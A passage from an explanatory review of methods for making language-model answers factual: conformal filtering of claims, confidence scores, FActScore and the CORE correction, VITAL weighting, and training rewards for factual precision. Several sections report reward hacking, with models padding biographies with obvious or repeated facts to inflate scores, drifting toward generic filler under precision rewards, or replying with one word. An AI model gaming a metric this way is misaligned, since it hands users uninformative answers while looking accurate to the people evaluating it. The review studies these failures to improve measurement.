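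Random deletion would also have come close to the target. Keeping a random 17.23% of the original answers intact and emptying the rest would have left an unsupported claim in 0.1723 × 0.3467, or 6.0%, of all answers. The other 94.0%, including the empty ones, would have counted as correct. The filter did better than this, but most of its apparent reliability comes from giving so few answers.

Whether the loss is worthwhile again depends on how harmful an error would be. The filter emptied or repaired flawed answers to about 33% of the questions, so it emptied at least 1.4 fully supported answers for each flawed one it emptied or repaired. The ratio was similar in Kumaran and colleagues' results for GPT-4o's abstentions.

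The other results at the 95% target vary widely. The last column uses the same subtraction as above.

| Model and questions | Fully supported before | Non-empty after | Fully supported among non-empty | Fully supported answers emptied, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.4% | 36.5% | 95.2% | 44.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.3% | 51.2% | 95.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.9% | 38.7% | 93.3% | 32.1% |
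| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.8% | 21.0% | 91.5% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8% | 60.2% | 94.6% | 6.6% |

These are minimums, and the true losses could be considerably higher, particularly in the last row.

### How far the retrieval tests generalise

At the 95% target, each test of GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions had about five non-empty answers, so the figure of 89.14% is imprecise. The 100 splits reuse the same 60 answers, so they add no new evidence about the model.

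With 30 calibration answers, the 95% threshold is the highest score of any unsupported calibration claim, so one unsupported claim that happens to score high can raise the threshold enough to delete every claim from most test answers. Rounding also raises the effective target to 30/31, or 96.8%. With 1,000 calibration answers, the effective target would be almost exactly 95% and the threshold would be much more stable, but the larger set would not by itself make the score better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones.

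The score is also not the model's confidence. Rehman and Yeh compute it from the passages that the searches returned:

$$\text{score}(c)=\max\Bigl(0,\;\max_{d}\; s(d)\times \text{sim}(c,d)\Bigr)$$

Here s(d) is the similarity between passage d and the search query that found it, and sim(c,d) is the similarity between the claim and the passage. A claim scores high if it resembles a passage that matched its query well. But a claim with the wrong year may resemble the passage almost as much as one with the right year, so this score is probably weak at catching errors of detail. The results apply only to conformal filtering with this score, and P(True) or sampling frequency might do better or worse.

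Each model checked its own claims for support. A claim that the model judged irrelevant or impossible to verify counted as unsupported, so some of the "errors" may be true statements.

### Searching in a fixed loop

In a related study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, September 2026) tested a system that rewrote its query after each search and stopped after three searches or when it found nothing new. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with the same three question sets and nearly the same score. Without a filter, 55.60% to 76.03% of answers were fully supported. At the 95% target, the overall rate was between 95.80% and 97.20%, but the filter kept only 4.41% to 31.09% of the claims, and 9.70% to 51.40% of the answers still contained any claims.

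GPT-4o-mini did worst on Natural Questions:

| Target | Non-empty answers | Fully supported, among non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.60% | 70.28% |
| 85% | 46.43% | 74.34% |
| 90% | 31.97% | 73.89% |
| 95% | 9.70% | 71.72% |

Raising the target from 85% to 95% emptied almost four-fifths of the remaining answers without making the others more reliable. The method still met its guarantee at the 95% target, with an overall rate of 96.43%, because empty answers count as correct. But more than a quarter of the answers that users would see contained an unsupported claim. There were only about three such answers in each test, so the small fall in the share of visible answers without unsupported claims, from 74.34% to 71.72%, could be chance. Still, there is no sign that the highest scores identified the most reliable claims.

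These tests can't show whether filtering empties fewer answers when the model directs its own searches. Rehman and Yeh also ran Llama on HotpotQA with a single search, and at the 95% target 20.97% of the answers stayed non-empty, compared with 22.00% when the model directed its own searches. They caution against drawing a general conclusion from this one comparison.

### When new answers differ from the calibration answers

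An operator who switches to a new model, or whose users start asking different questions, can no longer assume exchangeability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens in these cases. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model source texts to answer from. The researchers supplied the right source text with every question, which removed search errors from the experiment.

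In one test, Chen and colleagues set the threshold with the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had marked, then applied it to answers from the small open model Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was large on mathematics problems. Some scores based on entailment, which measure whether the source text implies the claim, seemed to still work when the model changed, but they kept far fewer true claims and failed when the researchers repeated the test with other models. The researchers conclude that operators should calibrate with the model and scoring method they will use in practice. Every change of model would require a new set of marked answers.

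In another test, the researchers added plausible errors. They had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite true claims as false ones, and kept a rewritten claim only if the model rated it as a mistake it could have made itself. They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with these distractors. The share of answers without false claims dropped sharply, and the drop was larger with more distractors. An operator could restore that share by setting a very high target, but would lose most of the true claims.

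Adding distractors to the calibration answers also helped. When 25% of the test claims were distractors, using the same proportion in calibration brought the results back to the target, while using 10% left them far below it. But matching the proportion also left many more answers with no claims at all. The scores couldn't separate the distractors from true claims, so any threshold that removed the distractors also removed the true claims. An operator would also have to know the proportion of such errors in advance.

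The distractor test is deliberately harsh, since models in ordinary use don't suddenly get an extra quarter of their true claims wrong. The first test is more worrying for operators because switching models is routine.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the claims are marked. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to mark claims and compared it with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. This supports using the model as a substitute for one human marker. But when markers disagree this often, a 95% guarantee means only that one particular marker would find no false claim in 95% of answers. Another marker might find considerably more errors.

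### Better scores

The main reply to these results is that the threshold method is sound, but the scores don't rank true claims above false ones well enough.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) scored each claim with a weighted combination of sampling frequency, stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and a token probability similar to P(True). They used calibration data to search for the weights that keep the most claims, recalculating the threshold each time they adjusted the weights. They then set the final threshold on a separate set of answers, so the guarantee still holds.

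In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, with a 90% target, filtering by sampling frequency alone kept 24% of the claims, while filtering by the combined score kept 39%. This is a substantial gain, but the filter still deleted more than 60% of the claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, and another language model had written many of those reference answers.

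A larger model doesn't reliably give better confidence scores. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters scored claims about equally well, although larger Llama models beat smaller ones. Asking the scorer for a number worked better than asking for true or false. Averaging several ratings and showing the scorer the source text also helped.

A small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole source text matched or beat stated confidence on biographies, but stated confidence kept more true claims on mathematics. Chen and colleagues report that the entailment model used over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, but the figures in their table give a factor of about 29. At high targets, every score they tried kept few of the true claims.

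### Thresholds and guarantees that vary by question

A single threshold applies to all subjects, even when the model is much more accurate on some than on others. Cherian and colleagues fit a threshold that depends on features of the question and answer, such as the topic. In the simplest case, this gives each group of questions its own guarantee. They tested it on biographies of people from Wikipedia, grouped by the number of views of each person's page. The error rate varied with the person's popularity under a single threshold, but was close to the target in every group when the threshold was adjusted.

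With the adjustment, the filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones, for whom the model's answers were less certain. The main biography tests also allowed up to three false claims per answer, because the available scores were too weakly related to the truth to support a useful guarantee of no errors. Mohri and Hashimoto had tried a similar relaxation, requiring only a certain fraction of the remaining claims to be true, and found that it saved little content.

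Cherian and colleagues recovered much more by letting the guarantee itself vary. The operator decides how much of each answer to keep, and the system reports the probability that the filtered answer contains no false claim. For the medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims:

| Method | Claims kept | Stated chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frequency, fixed target | 24% on average | 90% |
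| Combined score, fixed target | 39% on average | 90% |
| Combined score, variable guarantee | at least 70% for most questions | 50% to 85% |

For one question, about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed 90% guarantee deleted nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it.

The stated probabilities were well calibrated, so each one works as a confidence score for the filtered answer as a whole. But varying the guarantee doesn't remove more errors. A reader of the shingles answer gets almost all the text, with a 37% chance that at least one claim is false and no indication of which one. Many operators would consider that risk too high for a medical question, but the reader is at least told about it. Filtering to a fixed target deletes the answer, so the reader never learns the risk.

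### Keeping the steps that later steps need

Deleting claims one by one can also damage an argument. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) give the example of a problem about points on a straight line. In the model's solution, step 1 calculates the slope from two of the points, step 2 writes the slope in terms of an unknown p, and step 3 sets the two expressions equal. A later step makes an arithmetic mistake. The original filter deletes both the mistake and step 2, so step 3 refers to a missing expression. The remaining claims are all true, but a reader can't follow the solution.

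The new filter therefore requires each step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each step to the steps it relies on. The filter chooses only among sets that contain, for every step, all the steps it relies on, and calibration picks a threshold over these sets in the usual way. In the example, the filter keeps step 2 and deletes a true step that no remaining step relies on.

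On problems from MATH and FELM, another set of marked model answers, the method reached 90% under this stricter requirement while keeping at least 80% of the claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe the results as about as complete as those of the original filter, so the gain is mainly that the remaining text makes sense. The subject partly explains the high share of claims kept, since the original filter had removed only about a tenth of GPT-4's steps on MATH in 2024.

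Neither filter can correct the mistake in the straight-line problem. Both versions stop before the model's final answer, because it was wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore also gave filtered solutions back to the model as a starting point for a new attempt, which further improved factuality. This can restore content that the filter deleted, but the model may add new errors, so the system would have to filter the new solution too.

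## Why true but uninformative statements score highest

Even a confidence score that measures truth perfectly can favour generic statements, because a generic statement is at least as likely to be true as any specific statement that implies it. String probability also favours bland replies, but it does so because people write them so often.

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives four statements about the astronaut Michael Collins, each following from the one before. The confidence scores here are invented.

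| Statement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| He was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 | 0.90 |
| He was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 | 0.92 |
| He was the Command Module Pilot | 0.95 |
| He was a pilot | 0.99 |

If a specific statement S entails a general statement G, then G is true whenever S is true, and perhaps in other cases too:

$$P(G)=P(S)+P(G\text{ true and }S\text{ false})\;\ge\;P(S)$$

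A system that ranks statements by their probability of being true can't rank "Michael Collins flew on Apollo 11" above "Michael Collins was a pilot." With a threshold of 0.94, it would discard the first statement and keep the second.

Better calibration doesn't help, because scores that match the true frequencies must satisfy this inequality. A model's scores can violate it, just as its scores for rival answers can add up to more than 100%, but correcting that error would restore the preference for the general statement. Even with complete information, a model would give all four statements a score of 1, so the scores wouldn't show which one is most useful.

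### Generic statements as evidence

This preference does more harm when a system weighs statements as evidence. Suppose a model has to decide whether Haydn or Mozart wrote an unsigned letter. It lists three statements in favour of Haydn, each with a confidence of 0.97: the letter is in German, mentions music, and asks about money. It lists one statement in favour of Mozart, with a confidence of 0.7, that the letter complains about the Archbishop of Salzburg, Mozart's employer.

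Adding up the confidence scores gives Haydn 2.91 and Mozart 0.7. Log odds, which fixed one problem with belief graphs, make this one worse, with totals of 10.4 and 0.85. A threshold of 0.8 would remove the only statement that helps decide the question.

The three statements about German, music and money should count for nothing if they are equally true of both men's letters. Bayes' rule shows why. For a piece of evidence E and two candidate answers A and B,

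$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each answer. If 97% of Haydn's letters and 97% of Mozart's are in German, the ratio is 0.97/0.97 = 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how many such statements are added.

Suppose 60% of Mozart's letters complain about the Archbishop and 2% of Haydn's do. The complaint has a likelihood ratio of 30 in Mozart's favour. If the two men start out equally likely, the chance that Mozart wrote the letter is 97% if the complaint is there and 29% if it isn't. The model assigns a 70% probability to having read the line correctly, so the overall chance that Mozart wrote the letter is 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 29%, or about 76%.

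A likelihood ratio also depends on the candidates. "The letter is in German" would be strong evidence if the choice were between Haydn and Rossini. The statement's own confidence score can't show this, because it would be 0.97 whichever candidates were compared.

### Raising FActScore with obvious facts

Measures of accuracy for long answers have a similar weakness. Many researchers report factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures it for biographies. A language model splits the biography into claims, and a checker searches Wikipedia for support for each one.

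The score is the share of claims that are true, with every claim counted equally. A biography with 10 true and 10 false claims scores 50%. Adding 20 obvious facts raises the score to 75% (30 of 40) without correcting any errors. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by writing "Biden is a human" ten times.

They trained models to do this. They first wrote two summaries for each of five people. One gave facts that are true of almost anyone, such as that the footballer Adil Rami exists and can move. The other repeated a single fact in different words, such as that he plays football. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote similar texts about 1,000 or so other people. The researchers used these texts to tune one copy of Mistral for each style, and did the same with GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019. The tuned models wrote in their new style when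 given an ordinary request for a biography.

The table shows their scores on 112 people set aside for testing. The last column adds CORE, a correction that Jiang and colleagues propose.

| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.68% |
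| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.35% |

Without the correction, GPT-2's output scores 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, even though it gives the reader almost no information. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model must first generate at least one true fact about a person to repeat.

### How CORE chooses which claims to check

CORE selects some of the claims before the checker sees them. It gives each claim c a weight:

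$$w(c)=-\log P(c\mid H)$$

H is a list of nine background statements that hold for nearly any subject of a biography, such as that the person exists, breathes and is known to somebody. A claim that is almost certain given H has a weight close to 0, and a claim that would be true of few people has a large weight. A small language model estimates the claim's probability given each background statement separately, and CORE uses the highest estimate. A second model identifies claims that follow directly from a background statement, and CORE leaves those out.

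CORE then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim entails another. Only one of the four statements about Michael Collins can be in the set, and the version with the mission and the year has the largest weight. Twenty rewordings of "Adil Rami plays football" count once. The original text must also support a minimum share of the chosen claims, because the model that splits the text sometimes introduces errors.

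The rule also stops a model from covering every possibility. If a model doesn't know how a coin landed, it can claim both heads and tails, and half of its claims will be true. If the list of claims also includes the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, CORE can select that claim instead, which gives a score of 0.

The weights affect only the selection. The checker then looks up each selected claim as before, and the score is the share that have support. Ordinary biographies score a few points lower, perhaps because the most specific version of a fact is the most likely to contain a mistake.

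In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added repetitive sentences from the tuned models. Adding fewer than ten of these sentences was enough for the damaged biographies to score higher than the originals on FActScore. With CORE, the damaged versions never scored higher than the originals.

The correction affected ordinary answers more on medical questions, where the researchers used SAFE, a similar measure that checks claims by web search. CORE lowered the score for obvious facts from 83.6% to 4.23%, but it also lowered the score for ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. The researchers trained their models to cheat, so these experiments don't measure how often ordinary models pad their answers.

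Padding also raises scores on many measures that compare a summary with its source text. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended harmless, empty phrases to summaries. This often raised the scores from several specialised models by more than having a more accurate model write the summary did. Direct ratings from GPT-4o-mini were affected least. However, when the source contradicted well-known facts, GPT-4o-mini rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

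### Weighing truth against information

CORE can select claims without considering how likely they are to be true, because a checker looks them up afterwards. A system without a checker has to consider both how likely a claim is to be true and how informative it is. As an invented example, suppose such a system can show one of three statements about Adil Rami. The prior is the chance that a statement would be true of a person about whom the system has no data. The information, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the prior.

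| Statement | Chance of being true | Prior | Information (bits) | Truth × information | Minus 10 × chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | −0.009 |
| Is a footballer | 0.95 | 0.02 | 5.64 | 5.36 | 4.86 |
| Joined AC Milan | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 7.97 | 3.97 |

Scoring statements only by how likely they are to be true ranks "is a person" highest. Multiplying that probability by how informative the statement is ranks "joined AC Milan" highest, although it has a 40% chance of being wrong. Subtracting 10 times the chance of error ranks "is a footballer" highest.

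Which statement scores highest depends on the penalty for an error. "Joined AC Milan" scores highest when the penalty is below about 7.5, and "is a footballer" does from there up to about 107. Above that, the system scores best by showing nothing. "Is a person" never scores highest. It carries so little information that a 0.1% chance of error outweighs it once the penalty is above 1.44, and at lower penalties the other two statements score far higher.

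This scoring also changes the threshold rule from the worked example. If a true claim earns I bits instead of 1 point and a false one still costs λ, a claim with probability p of being true is worth showing when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+I}$$

At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.43 for "joined AC Milan", 0.64 for "is a footballer" and 0.9999 for "is a person". Using a single threshold for all claims assumes they are equally informative.

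Multiplying truth by information is unsafe without a substantial penalty for errors, because the number of bits has no upper limit. An elaborate guess with a prior probability of one in a billion carries about 30 bits. With a 30% chance of being true, it would score 9.0 on truth times information, higher than all three statements. The penalty of 10 would reduce its score to 2.0, below the two football statements.

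### Weighting claims by their importance to the question

A rare fact is informative in this sense even if the reader didn't ask for it. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, therefore weigh claims by their importance to the question. In their example, someone asks how many planets the solar system has. An answer that wrongly says nine still has high factual precision if it adds many correct details.

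In this method, GPT-4o labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" to the question, without considering whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that a trusted source supports. VITAL recall is the share of vital points in the source documents that the answer includes.

To test these measures, the researchers collected 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o write a long answer to each. GPT-4o then made two altered versions, one with the most important fact removed and one with it falsified. These are the results for questions that have a single correct answer:

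| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

An original answer had about 22 claims, only four of them vital. One false claim among the 22 lowers FActScore by less than 5 points, whichever claim it is. If the false claim is vital, VITAL precision falls by 24 points, because it leaves out the peripheral claims. Neither measure detects a missing fact, since both are calculated only from the claims in the answer.

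The gain was much smaller on open-ended requests such as biographies, where VITAL precision fell from 82.7% to 75.4% and FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital in these cases, and Wanner and colleagues say it's unclear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. The test may also overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4o both chose which fact to falsify and decided which claims were vital.

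VITAL precision weights all vital claims equally and gives other claims no weight. The researchers also tried weighting claims by rank, so that each counts more than the one below it, but they consider the assumptions behind this too strong. They leave open how to choose better weights, but suggest that the weights would have to reflect what users want.

### Training on the share of true claims

If developers reward factual precision in training, models can learn to exploit it without anyone intending it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta researchers, describes an early case. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

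Their reward for a well-formed answer has three parts:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu R$$

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web searches support. R is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance.

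The precision part favours safe claims more strongly as answers improve. Adding a claim that has a probability p of being supported raises the average value of this part only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{F}{T+1}$$

Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's probability of having support is higher than the answer's current precision score. If the score is 0.45, a claim that is 60% likely to have support is worth adding. At a score of 0.9, a claim must be more than 90% likely to have support, and such claims are more likely to be generic.

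Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these parts. The table gives averages over six sets of requests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
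| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims here, so the answers didn't become less detailed. This was partly because the extra 1 in the denominator gives longer answers a higher score. An answer consisting of one true claim earns 0.5, and one consisting of nine true claims earns 0.9. But the judge chose the answers less often. Adding the detail reward raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The relevance reward corrected this, with precision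 less than 2 points lower than when training on precision alone.

A simpler kind of training did make answers less detailed. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest precision. This raised average precision to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

All these scores come from automatic checkers, not human raters. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce the gains and failed. They trained the same Llama model with five methods, including the Meta one. On their common tests, no method clearly beat the model without this training, apart from a small gain for the Meta method and a misleading one for FAITH, which rewards short answers and appropriate refusals.

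FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, against 12 for the untrained model. The training had taught the model to reply with a word or a short sentence. FAITH ranked last on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

Amatya and colleagues also counted "filler", meaning claims that are true but don't address the request. The Meta reward rose with the amount of filler, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained with that reward contained some. That was the lowest figure among the methods that produced long answers, so it doesn't show that the reward caused the filler. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered these methods' precision by 4 to 15 points. This is an upper limit, because human reviewers, when they agreed with each other, agreed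 with only 55% of the filter's removals.

The reproduction confirms that a model can earn this reward with claims the reader didn't ask for. It doesn't refute the original results, because it trained each method only once and ran the Meta method for a tenth of the published training steps.

### When one error loses the whole reward

*Only Say What You Know* compares the Meta reward with a stricter one that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a strict reward, which is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise. An empty answer passes under conformal filtering, which sets the same requirement. The researchers therefore penalised answers that were too short to judge, but models could still get a higher reward by writing less.

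They then tried to reward useful content directly. For each question, two language models wrote checklists of points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists. Covering all the required points earns a coverage score C of 0.8, and covering only some earns a proportional part of this. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once the answer covers every required point. The balanced reward is

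$$\text{reward}=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,R$$

Here G is 1 if no sentence is unsupported, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's.

Suppose a question has five required points. A one-sentence answer that is certainly true and covers one of them has G = 1 and C = 0.16, and scores 0.56 if the judge doesn't prefer it. A full answer that covers all five and is preferred by the judge scores 0.92 without an error and 0.42 with one, so it is the better choice if it has at least a 29% chance of having no errors. Under the strict reward, the one-sentence answer is the better choice unless the full answer is also certain to be correct.

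The table shows results for Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. "Grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "coverage" is the average checklist score.

| Reward | Qwen: grounded | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek: grounded | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Strict | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
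| Strict, with detail and preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Half strict, half checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Balanced | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

The strict reward roughly doubled the share of answers that were grounded or better, but the DeepSeek model made less than half as many claims, and its coverage fell by more than half. Rewarding the checklist alone led to more claims and better coverage, but fewer grounded answers than before training.

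Wang and colleagues recommend the balanced reward, which also did better than no training on two other kinds of task, including creative writing. But for the DeepSeek model, the simple half-and-half reward gave almost the same coverage and many more grounded answers. The coverage gains may also be overstated, because the same process produced the checklists for training and testing, so the models could have learned what such checklists tend to contain.

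Other researchers have tried to prevent short or padded answers without a list of required content. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reports that models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. One remedy it tested gives the model a bonus when a judge finds its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. The experiments still showed a trade-off between accuracy and the number of claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines a factual checklist with a general quality score and a penalty for long or repetitive answers. The penalty discourages padding but could also discourage detail.

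Penalising omissions is easiest when the request specifies the content. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of claims and asked for a text that included all of them and no others. They scored the result by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of the listed claims that appear in the text. A text that includes one of 20 listed claims and no others has a precision of 100% but an F1 of only about 10%.

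To train a model for this, they randomly removed some claims from each list and generated a second text from the shorter list. The longer text is the better response to the full list and the shorter text to the reduced one, so the model can't just learn to prefer one length. Average F1 for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 69.1% to 91.0%. An open question doesn't come with such a list, so a system would first have to decide what a good answer should contain.

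## Making a doubtful claim vaguer or stating the doubt

Deleting a doubtful claim also discards any part of it that is correct. A system can instead make the claim less specific, or keep it and indicate how likely it is to be true.

Suppose someone asks where Abraham Lincoln was born. The correct answer is Sinking Spring Farm, near the town of Hodgenville in Kentucky. In an invented set of 100 sampled answers, 60 name that farm and 25 name Knob Creek Farm, also near Hodgenville, where he lived as a small boy. Another 8 name Elizabethtown, Kentucky, and 7 name places in Indiana or Illinois. Broader answers cover more of the samples:

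| Answer | Samples covered | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking Spring Farm | 60 | Find the exact site |
| Near Hodgenville, Kentucky | 85 | Find the town |
| Kentucky | 93 | Name the state |
| The United States | 100 | Very little |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system would answer with the town, and with a threshold of 0.9 it would answer with the state. All four answers are true, so each step to a vaguer answer discards correct detail. A reader who needs the town can do without the farm, but "Kentucky" is too vague for that reader because the state has 120 counties. It is still enough for someone who wants to know whether Lincoln was born in a slave state, or in Illinois, which he represented in Congress.

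### How Conformal Linguistic Calibration makes claims vaguer

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) introduced an early version of this idea, a method called DRAG. It samples several answers and combines them into one that is only as specific as the model's uncertainty allows. DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average when the test accepted correct answers at several levels of detail.

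Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, produce a whole series of vaguer versions and choose among them:

1. The system samples 100 answers from a model and groups those that mean the same thing.
2. It starts with the most frequent answer and adds the others in order of similarity. For the date of Brexit, it would add 2019 to 2020 before it added 2016, even if 2016 was more frequent. Sets built by frequency alone are often hard to describe in one phrase.
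3. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers inside the set and excludes those outside.
4. The operator chooses a target for accuracy, and the system uses marked questions to find how many of the samples a claim must cover to meet it.

The last step gives a statistical guarantee similar to that of conformal filtering. It tests each level separately, because GPT-4o may write a "vaguer" claim that doesn't follow from the more specific one, and accuracy could then fall as claims cover more samples. For about 50 claims, one of the researchers worked out by hand which sampled answers each one covered. Compared with the intended sets, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.91.

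Jiang and colleagues measure a claim's specificity as the negative logarithm of its probability given what the question already establishes, much like the weights in CORE. They have a model estimate this probability, and they replace people's names with "PersonX" so that facts the model learned about a person don't affect the result.

### Results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

The tests used answers from Llama 3 8B. On both question sets, accuracy rose and specificity fell steadily as the claims covered more samples. Accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, so the method was not much more cautious than its target required.

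On SimpleQA, the small model's vaguer answers were correct more often than GPT-4o's ordinary ones, which are right 38.2% of the time. This doesn't show that the small model knows more, because the marking instructions accept any answer consistent with the reference. If the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, "Somebody wrote it" counts as correct. GPT-4o also wrote the vaguer claims, so they could contain some of its own knowledge.

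The method also beat abstention by a wide margin on SimpleQA, where the small model was rarely confident enough to answer well. But Jiang and colleagues matched the two methods by comparing the share of questions skipped with the share of samples covered. Skipping 60% of questions and covering 60% of samples may not give readers the same amount of information, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more useful at a given accuracy.

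Vaguer claims can still be wrong. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the model first answered Kiev, which was wrong. The next version, a major cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. Only "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was correct, and it did not identify a city.

### A model trained to rewrite claims

Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to do the rewriting by itself. They used 3,770 examples from the two question sets, each with a claim, a required level of confidence and a suitable rewrite. They then tested the model on claims from biographies, which were not in its training data. Its factual precision rose with the required confidence, while the same model without this fine-tuning did not follow the levels consistently. In tests from an earlier version of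 the paper, a model without this fine-tuning that was told to be less specific often just replaced names with "someone" or "something".

The trained model's rewrites vary in quality:

| Original claim | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776 | Unchanged at every level | Keeps a well-known fact |
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India | Keeps the state |
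| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954 | He was born on the 12th of a month in 1954 | Drops the month but keeps the day |
| The same claim, at a higher level | There is no available information about his birthdate | Makes a new claim, which may be false |

The last rewrite is not a vaguer version of the original. It turns the model's uncertainty into a statement about what information exists.

### Vaguer claims in long answers

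*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them. Its system splits a long answer into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, deletes the claim if there is none, and joins the remaining claims into a new text.

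They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possible subjects:

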